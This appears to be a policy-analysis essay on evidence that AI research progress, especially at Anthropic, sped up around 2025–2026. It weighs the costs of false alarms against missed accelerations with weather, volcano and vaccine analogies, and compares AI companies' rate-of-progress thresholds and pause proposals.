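Kwa (2026) based his figure on code output, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backward from METR's conclusion that the pace of progress had doubled. She did not work on METR's investigation or see the redacted evidence. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Research takes chips as well as researchers' time, and if the two matter equally, researchers' work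 has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up further, and she estimated it at about ten times for the present.

Her figure can't confirm METR's because it assumes that METR is right. The reports from Anthropic's staff are separate evidence, but METR has found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In April, the staff's figure was 2.6 times as high as Greenblatt's. Dividing their later figure of 12 by 2.6 gives about 4.6, which Greenblatt's formula converts to 1.9 times the old rate of progress. The close match is partly luck, because both the discount and the formula are guesses, but it shows that METR's conclusion doesn't require implausible assumptions about what AI can do for researchers.

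METR's interviews suggest that people still do the most important work. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Other causes also remain possible. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, according to dprkay, and one called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

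### Two more measurements from autumn 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. This doubling time falls between METR's January estimates of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. Progress was still fast, but the figure shows no sign of a second trend break around Mythos. It describes models from several companies, so it fits the industry-wide estimate of 1.4 better than Anthropic's 1.9.

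The same update included tasks without clear answers, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, gains on well-specified tasks will overstate how quickly AI can take over that research.

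Research judgement is hard to measure because a good idea can fail if the code is bad. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates judgement from coding. The model under test reads a research problem, proposes an experiment and interprets the results, while another AI model writes all the code. The tested model can keep proposing experiments until it has used 40 hours on one AI chip. The benchmark has eight problems, including how to select training data and how to make a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and compared them with the best human attempt on each problem. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding model.

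The main measure is how much computing a model saves. If the expert took 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, though the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5 months.

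That break also came before Mythos. Jaffe and Sherburn placed it about four months earlier, at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But their final scores, which compare a model's final result with the expert's regardless of computing time, showed no break. By that measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Both results can be true, because experiments bring smaller gains as a project goes on. Suppose an expert reaches 95 percent of the final score after 20 hours and spends the next 20 on the remaining 5 percent. A model that is about 5 percent better at every point reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40, so its compute multiplier is 2 even though its results are only about 5 percent better. The compute multiplier can therefore rise steeply as models approach the experts' level, even if their results improve at a steady rate.

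The saving still matters because a shortage of chips is one of the main constraints on AI research. But a sudden change in how quickly models reach a human standard is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than a similar change in the quality of their work would be. The benchmark also uses problems with quick, checkable results, so it measures a narrower kind of judgement than the open-ended tasks in METR's update do.

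### Would an early verdict have been right?

A claim in April that Anthropic had entered a period of faster progress would probably have been right. METR's central estimate is that the company's pace nearly doubled, and its internal models make it hard to argue that a one-time jump explains the whole increase. The evidence for faster progress in AI generally is much weaker, since the estimated speedup is 1.4 times and time horizons show no clear change.

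The evidence for the announcement would still have been poor. The ratio of 4.3 was far too high. The ratio of 1.86 now looks remarkably accurate, but a four-month jump alone would have produced one at least as high. Mythos was also a bad guide to when progress sped up. METR compares progress before and after October 2025, and the break in TasteVal is in December. Mythos came too late to have started the faster trend, though it may have been the first public model to make it visible.

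Early judgments about the jump are least reliable about its cause. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos to human research, whereas METR thinks AI assistance is mainly responsible for the pace of progress in late 2026. If both are right, the jump did not come from the process that has kept progress fast since then. An observer who took Mythos as proof that AI was already speeding up its own development would have drawn a conclusion that the jump did not support, although it became more accurate later.

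The sceptics were also wrong on some points. Todd's doubts about AI's contribution were reasonable given the estimates available in April. But one of his two leading explanations, an unusually large training run, doesn't fit METR's finding about compute if it is meant to explain the whole year's progress. Waiting for the next public releases would also have misled him, because both Opus models made it look as if nothing had changed.

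It is also too early to call the change a faster growth regime. METR's estimate covers only about one year, and the cause of the faster rate is still in dispute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the details outsiders would need to assess this. METR published its assessment 13 months after the estimated break and seven months after the jump, and it needed access to unreleased models to make it.

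## What does a false alarm cost, and what does a missed acceleration cost?

Seven months after the Mythos jump, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic had sped up. A government that waited for that conclusion would have lost seven months of preparation, while one that acted on the jump in April would have risked responding to an acceleration that wasn't happening. To choose between those risks, a government needs to estimate how likely it is that progress has sped up and how bad each mistake would be.

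### A rule for deciding when to act

Weather services sort outcomes into four categories, depending on whether forecasters issued a warning and whether the storm came. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) sets out the version American forecasters use. The same categories work for AI progress.

| | Progress has sped up | Progress has not sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Timely response | False alarm (costs F) |
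| Don't act | Missed acceleration (costs M) | Nothing lost |

F is the net loss from acting when progress has not sped up. M is the net loss from not acting when it has, which is the harm the measure would have prevented minus the losses it would have caused. Each is the difference between acting and not acting in the same circumstances, so acting when progress has sped up and not acting when it hasn't both count as zero.

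If p is the probability that progress has sped up, acting has an average cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an average cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

The threshold for a policy response is a 50 percent chance of acceleration if the two mistakes are equally bad, and a 5 percent chance if a missed acceleration is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

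*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to volcanoes. For Whakaari, a New Zealand island where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, it assumes that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average. By the formula above, closing the island is worthwhile once the probability of an eruption passes 0.5 / 4.5, or 11 percent.

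Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so the next table uses made-up ones for three measures, with M set at 20. In the earlier worked example, one jump raised the probability of a faster growth regime to 31 percent and a second raised it to 64 percent.

| Measure | F | Threshold | After one jump (31%) | After two jumps (64%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing and reporting | 1 | 5% | Worth it | Worth it |
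| Three-month hold on release | 10 | 33% | Just short | Worth it |
| Broad halt to development | 40 | 67% | Far short | Just short |

After one jump, the average loss is 6.9 from holding the model and 6.2 from releasing it, so a slightly higher M would reverse the decision. The probability is well above the threshold for extra testing, which was already worthwhile before the jump because the starting probability of 10 percent was twice that threshold.

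The table uses the same M for every measure to show the effect of F, but a halt would probably prevent more harm than testing would. If M were only 2 for extra testing, its threshold would be 33 percent, the same as for the hold, despite its low F.

The rule also works with more than two options. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, have the forecaster calculate the average loss from each of four warning levels, from green to red, and issue the level with the lowest loss. They consider the losses both the hardest part to estimate and the most important, and argue that an agency is in a weak position if it can't state its losses and let outsiders criticise them.

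### Is it worth waiting for another release?

A government can also wait for the next model before deciding. Imagine 260 jumps like the one in the example. Progress has sped up in 80 of these cases (31 percent) and not in the other 180. The next model jumps again in 48 of the 80 cases (60 percent) and 27 of the 180 (15 percent).

| Policy on the three-month hold | Needless holds | Missed accelerations | Late holds | Total cost |
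|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold after the first jump | 180 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Never hold | 0 | 80 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Hold only after a second jump | 27 | 32 | 48 | 910, plus the cost of being late |

If each late hold loses 5 of the 20 units that a prompt one would have saved, waiting loses 1,150 units in total, which is still less than any other policy. That remains true unless each late hold loses more than 14 of the 20 units.

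Waiting helps here because the next release, which will move the probability to either 64 or 17 percent, could change the decision. It couldn't change the decision on extra testing, which is worthwhile at both probabilities, or on a halt, since even 64 percent is below the threshold for one. Only a third jump in a row, which would raise the probability to 88 percent, would justify a halt on these figures.

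The harm from waiting depends on what has to be ready and by when. The government in the earlier example expects serious trouble from models that score 170. If progress has doubled, such a model arrives six months after the jump, so waiting three months for another release uses up half the time. A safety standard that takes ten months to write would then be seven months late instead of four. If the jump was only a level shift, the same wait would make the standard a month late instead of two months early.

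The next release may also provide very little evidence, as happened with the two smaller Claude models that followed Mythos. A government that decides to wait should therefore say in advance which model would count as a fair test, and set a date by which it will decide even if no such model has been released.

Another option is to start the hold and end it early if the evidence is reassuring. If evaluators could usually answer the question in six weeks, a needless hold would cost about 5 instead of 10, and the threshold would drop to 20 percent, which is low enough for one jump to justify a hold.

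### The cost of acting needlessly

A needless hold deprives people of whatever the model would have done for them in those three months. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, points out that limits on release fall on companies and ordinary users, though only a few people would misuse the model. Restrictions can also outlast the reason for them. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have done far more harm than a few months' delay.

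A company that holds back a model also gives its rivals time to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. If so, a company could lose most of its lead during a three-month hold, and the hold would protect the public only until someone else released a similar model. Both effects raise the threshold, which would go from 33 to 60 percent if F were 15 instead of 10 and M were 10 instead of 20. A hold that all the leading companies observed would avoid much of this problem, but it would be harder to arrange and would delay more products.

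False alarms may also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely in tornado warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In the worked example, a government that raised the alarm after every jump would have a similar record, with 69 percent of its alarms false.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that turned out to be false). With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. Longer warning times saved lives, and their effect was about as large as that of false alarms. Simmons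 and Sutter concluded that forecasters couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

Later surveys suggest otherwise. Lim and colleagues questioned about 4,000 adults in the southeastern states in 2016. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they had taken protective action after a tornado warning. People had little idea what the ratio was, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. About 30 percent of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false.

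Neither result is decisive. Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, but places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons their data didn't capture. Other work is also mixed. PreventionWeb describes an experiment at the University of Washington as evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, from the same university, in which lowering the false-alarm ratio made no significant difference to whether people followed winter weather warnings. Both findings can be true if only large differences in accuracy affect behavior. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), also cited by Lim and colleagues, found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

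The effect on AI policy could be stronger or weaker. A household learns within an hour whether a tornado has come, but a government may not know for a year or more whether an AI alarm was false. AI alarms will also be much rarer, so each could affect an agency's reputation more. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024), policy researcher Anton Leicht warns that if advocates predict rapid progress and a plateau follows, policymakers will distrust their later warnings, even though progress after a plateau may be especially fast.

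As a rough calculation, suppose a false alarm makes the next real response 10 percent less effective, and a real acceleration has a 50 percent chance of coming later. With M at 20, the lost credibility adds 1 to F. The threshold for a hold rises only from 33 to 35 percent, but the threshold for extra testing nearly doubles, from 5 to 9 percent. An agency can avoid most of that loss of credibility by presenting the tests as routine checks instead of announcing that AI progress has sped up. Ardid and colleagues suggest something similar for volcanoes. Officials could describe alerts as signs of higher risk, as fire-danger ratings do, instead of as predictions of an eruption.

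### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976, a new influenza virus infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most cases were mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, but scientists thought the virus was descended from the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) adds that evidence that pandemics came in cycles made another one seem more likely. The federal government decided to vaccinate the whole country.

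The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. By December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* reports that early figures put the rate among vaccinated people at about seven times the normal rate. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be more than 400 cases in total, although later studies disagreed about whether the vaccine was responsible. The government stopped the programme after ten weeks, and the episode did lasting damage to public confidence.

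A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* argues that if the virus had been spreading, protection against it would have far outweighed the small risk from the vaccine. Even a low probability of a repeat of 1918 could have justified a large programme. Also in 1976, authorities evacuated people living near La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, and the feared eruption didn't come. Ardid and colleagues report that people later judged the evacuation justified.

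The stronger criticism is that the government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus appeared anywhere else. A virologist who advised President Gerald Ford defends his opposition to this plan in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, arguing that immediate vaccination was the best course the science could support at the time. Waiting carried a risk, because influenza can spread faster than health workers can vaccinate people. But production was the slow step that had to start early, and any injuries came only from giving people the vaccine. A stockpile would have kept most of the benefit of acting early and avoided most of the harm from a false alarm.

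A government can draft a safety standard after one jump in AI capability and decide whether to enforce it after the next. Drafting early wastes little effort if progress turns out not to have sped up, and it avoids most of the delay in responding if it has.

### The cost of responding late

The harm from a missed acceleration grows with time. In the earlier examples, the best model after a year scored 16 points higher with a doubled rate than with a level shift, and even the lowest alarm threshold took 13 months on average to detect the doubling. By then, the models that scored 170 and 186 would both already be out.

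Some measures can start late without losing much. A company that doesn't hold back one model can still hold back the next. Others take a long time, or become impossible once the moment has passed:

- A government agency needs time to hire specialists, and a legislature needs time to pass a law and fund it.
- Companies can't go back and record how quickly their researchers worked before AI began to help them, so a missing baseline stays missing.
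- If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that outsiders can more easily remove such a model's safeguards.

Leicht describes how a plateau in AI progress could make a late response even more harmful. During the plateau, chips keep getting cheaper and more businesses build AI into their products. When progress resumes, developers can use far more computing power, and new models spread quickly through products that people already use. Early versions of ChatGPT had serious flaws, but few people depended on ChatGPT then. The same flaws in a later system could do much more damage before anyone fixed them, and regulators would have less time to respond.

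Still, M isn't necessarily large. Faster progress also brings benefits sooner, and a missed acceleration does harm only if a danger arrives before people are ready for it. METR thought the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, even though it later concluded that the company had been moving about twice as fast since the previous autumn. Governments lost time to prepare for later models in the months before that conclusion, but the value of that time depends on what those models can do.

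### How much evidence should policymakers demand?

In a report written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy, and the experts who do disagree about how much evidence to require.

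In 2024, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answer that such a standard can prevent people from gathering the evidence. Companies control much of the information about their own systems and have little reason to publish anything that makes them look bad. Casper and colleagues also compare current calls for more evidence with campaigns in which tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

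Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on distinguishing two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as releasing certain models. Process regulation requires developers to follow certain procedures, such as registering models, keeping records of computing use, commissioning outside risk assessments or reporting incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because the records will supply the missing evidence.

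Under the rule for acting, process regulation has a low F, so a small probability is enough to justify it, while a restriction on release has a high F and needs much stronger evidence. On this reading, Casper and Bommasani disagree less than they seem to, since a duty to report commits a government to little. Critics worry that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that policymakers would still have to choose to go further, and that democracies shouldn't protect themselves from information. That reply works well for a duty to keep records, but it probably underestimates the burden of outside assessments on smaller developers.

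In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the calculation itself. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction either, and a restriction could make the danger worse. They add that governments shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

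This objection is stronger against M than against p. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty about an unknowable future from uncertainty that further measurement can remove. Their example of the second kind is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers thought it had about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but more observations settled the matter. Whether AI progress has already sped up is a similar question. Past releases show roughly how common jumps are, and later releases or access to unreleased models can settle whether progress has sped up. The harm that faster progress would do if nobody responded is much harder to measure.

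Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. They want more funding for research on risks, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and better defences for hospitals, power grids and other vulnerable systems. Most of these would be useful even if AI progress slowed. They oppose measures to keep advanced AI in a few hands, but in their later essay they accept that testing before release could give defenders more time.

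Resilience doesn't remove the timing problem, though. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is bad at all of this. If AI progress doubled in speed, defences built at the usual pace would be ready too late. So their approach is also a reason to start early, and a jump could help persuade a slow government to begin.

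Leicht also wants governments to build expertise and gain access to information, because these remain useful whether progress speeds up or stalls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more transparency and for developer reporting that produces evidence. There is therefore broad support for the least burdensome of the three measures, and the main disagreement is over holds and halts.

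### Where the rule breaks down

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of M. For the three-month hold, the threshold is 83 percent if M is 2, 33 percent if M is 20 and 5 percent if M is 200. Two people who agree about the chance that progress has sped up could still reach opposite decisions if they estimate M differently.

The rule stops being useful if M is infinite. Some people regard human extinction as an infinite loss because it would also prevent all future lives. The threshold is then zero for any measure with a finite F, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of faster progress would justify a permanent halt. A jump wouldn't change that decision, because the probability was already above zero before it. If the halt could also lead to a catastrophe, for instance by handing the lead to a reckless developer, F would be infinite too and the threshold would be undefined.

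Part of the problem goes away if M includes only the harm that the measure would prevent, rather than the whole catastrophe. If extinction counts as a loss of 100,000 units and a three-month hold would lower its probability by 0.01 percentage points, M is 10 before subtracting the losses the hold would cause. This makes the calculation manageable for anyone who treats extinction as a finite loss, but it requires an estimate of how much a hold would help, and nobody has a reliable one.

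M can also be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that concentrating AI in a few companies would leave society with fewer defences and a single point of failure. If they are right, some restrictions would do more harm when progress is fast than when it is slow, and no number of jumps would justify them. The probability of an acceleration would matter only after supporters had shown that those restrictions work.

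A false alarm may also hurt different people from those a timely response would protect. Ardid and colleagues note that closures at Whakaari cost tour operators money, while a missed eruption mostly kills or injures visitors and workers. The losses from a hold on an AI model would similarly fall on its developer and customers, but a missed acceleration could harm anyone. A company weighing only its own losses would set a higher threshold for a hold than a government should.

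When M is uncertain but finite, policymakers can instead calculate how large it would have to be to justify a response. The values below use the probabilities from the worked example.

| Measure | F | M needed after one jump | M needed after two jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing and reporting | 1 | more than 2.25 | more than 0.6 |
| Three-month hold on release | 10 | more than 22.5 | more than 5.6 |
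| Broad halt to development | 40 | more than 90 | more than 22.5 |

After one jump, a measure is worth taking if it would save at least 2.25 times as much in a real acceleration as it would waste in a false alarm. After two jumps, it needs to save only a little over half as much. People who disagree about the value of M may still agree on whether a measure meets these thresholds.

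## How do AI companies' if-then commitments treat jumps and rates?

Most triggers in AI companies' if-then commitments depend on what a model can do, so a jump matters only if it takes the model past a threshold. The exception is AI research automation, for which the companies have written conditions about the rate of progress.

Thresholds of the first kind are common. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR comparison of twelve published safety policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

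A model can jump ahead of trend without crossing a new capability threshold, as Anthropic's Mythos did when it came in four or five months ahead. Anthropic has one threshold for models that help people make known biological or chemical weapons, and a higher one for help with new weapons. It had applied the lower threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it judged that Mythos had not reached the higher one. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking skill, which no threshold covered. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had put off defining a hacking threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the hacking category.

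### Three thresholds for the pace of research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for faster AI progress. Anterola and colleagues compared the versions below in July 2026.

Anthropic's version, from April 2026, has two conditions. First, the company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and that the trend could therefore lead to even faster progress.

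Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in one year, and doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to achieve it.

The policy was not always clear about this. In February, Anthropic described the threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It later said this could mean either doubled capability gains or doubled researcher productivity, and chose the first meaning. It changed the threshold again in July. In Cotra's paraphrase, progress must now be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. That is easier to check than a comparison with how fast the company would have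 moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

OpenAI's threshold, from April 2025, is a model that causes a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement and suggests that, at the threshold, such a step would take four weeks. Three months at that rate would produce about three new generations.

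Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold is met when people have used a model to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company gives no number, baseline period or minimum duration for this acceleration.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required speed-up | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantially" faster |
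| Compared with | Progress without significant AI help | 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| How long it must last | A year, unless the company expects a doubling sooner | "Several months" | Not stated |
| Could one jump be enough? | Yes, if it leads the company to expect a doubling caused by AI | No | Depends on the reading |
| What must follow | No automatic pause since February 2026 | A halt to development until adequate safeguards exist | Stronger security, at Google DeepMind's level 3 |

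Each company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble checking the companies' decisions.

The word "expect" gives Anthropic the most freedom to act early. If a model jumped far above trend and experiments showed that it could do much of the company's research, Anthropic could declare the threshold crossed without waiting a year. But it could also say, on the same evidence, that it did not expect a doubling. OpenAI's wording makes a false alarm much less likely, but it also delays the response. By the time OpenAI had confirmed three months of fivefold progress, it would have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months.

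### One threshold for every company

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would let outsiders compare companies and check their claims. The minimum applies when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months.

They chose these numbers because they put a company as far ahead of its old trend as Anthropic's doubling does. At a doubled rate, a company makes two years of progress in one year, so it ends up one year ahead. At five times the old rate, it makes 15 months of progress in three months, which again puts it one year ahead. In general,

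lead over the old trend = (speed-up − 1) × how long it lasts.

The lead is 12 months in both cases, (2 − 1) × 12 in one and (5 − 1) × 3 in the other. This depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three and assuming that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024.

An evaluator fits a line to a company's past scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and uses the line's slope as the baseline. The evaluator subtracts the score of the company's previous record-setting model from that of the latest one and divides by the time between their releases. If that rate is at least five times the baseline and the models came out at least three months apart, the company has crossed the threshold. If they came out less than three months apart, the evaluator instead compares the latest model with the most recent record-setting model that is at least three months older.

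The two rules agree only about a fivefold speed-up that lasts three months. A company whose progress tripled for a year would be two years ahead of trend, twice the lead that Anthropic's rule requires, but it would not meet the common threshold even if it kept up that pace for a decade. Anterola and colleagues intend the threshold as a minimum that every company could accept, and companies can set stricter ones. But the threshold is so lenient that METR's estimate for Anthropic, about 1.9 times the old rate, falls far short of it.

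### Mythos did not pass the test

Anterola and colleagues tried their method on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. They compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5 because the previous record-setting model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months older than Mythos.

| Models | Points gained | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
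| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 138 − 122 = 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos | 161 − 145 = 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos | 161 − 152 = 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Neither ratio reaches 5. To pass the test against Opus 4.5, Mythos would have needed a score of about 175, or 14 points more than it got.

The ratio of 2.66 is also higher than the 1.86 that Anthropic found with the break at the same model. Much of the difference comes from using only two scores, the first of which was below trend. The baseline trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.4 points a year, would have reached about 150 by the release of Opus 4.5, which scored only 145. Mythos, at 161, was about 5 points above the trend. So nearly a third of the 16-point gain between the two models only made up the earlier shortfall. If Opus 4.5 had been on trend, the ratio would have been about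 1.8.

### A single large jump would pass

The test requires two models at least three months apart, but it doesn't require progress to be fast throughout those three months or afterwards. At five times the baseline, a company gains about 20 points in three months, so one model that scored 20 points higher than its predecessor after a three-month gap would cross the threshold on the day it came out. If the next models gained an ordinary 4 points a quarter, the jump would be only a level shift.

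So the test measures a lead over the trend, but doesn't distinguish a lead produced by one jump from one produced by steady fast progress. A jump large enough to pass would put a model a full year ahead of trend, compared with four or five months for Mythos, and could easily justify a response to the model itself. It would be weaker evidence about how soon later models will arrive, which is what a rate threshold should indicate.

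A second problem is that the ratio depends on the release date. Suppose a company releases a model that is one year ahead of trend on the day it comes out. The ratio is 5 if the release comes three months after the previous one, 3 if it comes after six months, and 2 if it comes after a year. A company could also avoid the threshold by holding back a finished model while the trend caught up. Anterola and colleagues recognise this and suggest using the date the model became available inside the company, with outside audits if necessary. METR did something similar in its investigation of Anthropic. According to Brinsa, it learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

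Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline period, because a moving baseline can hide an acceleration. If progress became 50 percent faster every year and evaluators always compared it with the year before, they would find a ratio of 1.5 each time. After four years, progress would be about five times as fast as at the start, but no comparison would have shown even a doubling.

But someone has to choose the fixed period. Anthropic's February wording refers to 2018 to 2024, and OpenAI's refers to 2024 alone. On Epoch AI's public index, the best scores rose by only 8.3 points a year before the trend break of April 2024. Double that rate is 16.6 points a year, and the industry's ordinary pace since the break would almost qualify. The 43.6 points a year for Mythos would be 5.3 times the earlier rate and would pass the common test. That comparison mixes two versions of the index and sets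 one company against the whole industry, so it proves nothing about Mythos, but it shows how much the result depends on the baseline.

The scores also measure past progress, so the latest one can't include whatever speed-up the new model will bring. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason to treat the threshold as conservative, because progress will probably speed up further once researchers start using the model.

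Finally, the calculation doesn't test whether AI caused the speed-up. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking this by looking for faster gains on benchmarks of AI research skills and for sudden increases in the computing power used for training or experiments. They add that a faster rate might call for more safety measures whatever its cause, since weapons, hacking and job losses would become more urgent. This is a good argument for preparing, though how long the faster rate will last still depends on its cause.

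### Davidson's proposal to pause at a doubling

Tom Davidson's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, suggests a rule that gives more weight to persistence. Davidson considers it extremely dangerous for AI to triple the pace of software progress, meaning better algorithms, training methods and tools, without extra chips. He wants companies to pause earlier, when the pace has doubled, unless they already have strong protections.

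His main warning sign is three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 pace, in 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. For a company that used to halve the compute needed for training each year, that means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. He chose such a long period to make it less likely that a lucky run would cause a false alarm. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is less of a worry, and he would accept one year's worth of progress in six months as the warning sign. If the cause is unclear, the company should pause at least temporarily while it investigates and considers whether progress will slow again.

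The formula for the lead gives each rule's response time. A company gains one extra month of progress every month at a doubled rate, and two at a tripled rate. Anthropic's rule requires a lead of 12 months, Davidson's main rule requires 18, and his faster rule requires 6. The table assumes exact measurements and a company that was progressing at the baseline rate before the speed-up.

| Rule | Rate doubles | Rate triples | Rate rises fivefold |
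|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: two years' progress in one | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anterola and colleagues: five times the rate for three months | Never | Never | 3 months |
| Davidson: three years' progress in 18 months | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Davidson, if AI is very likely the cause | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

Davidson's rules apply only to software progress. If Anthropic's software had improved at 2.5 times the old rate since October 2025, which fits Cotra's estimate, the company would have gained 18 extra months of progress by October 2026. Davidson's main warning sign would then have appeared just as METR was finishing its investigation. His baseline is older than METR's, so the sign could have appeared months earlier or later.

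All four rules could fail if capability jumps suddenly, because a model might triple the pace of research before even a doubling appears in the records. Davidson therefore adds a second warning sign, based on what the model can do. For example, a company would give each new model ten AI research tasks to complete on its own. If the model can't do five of them, the company can be confident that it won't greatly speed up progress. If it can, the company pauses and lets a few employees use the model in a randomised trial that measures how much faster they work. If the company then decides to continue, it reviews that decision monthly for six months.

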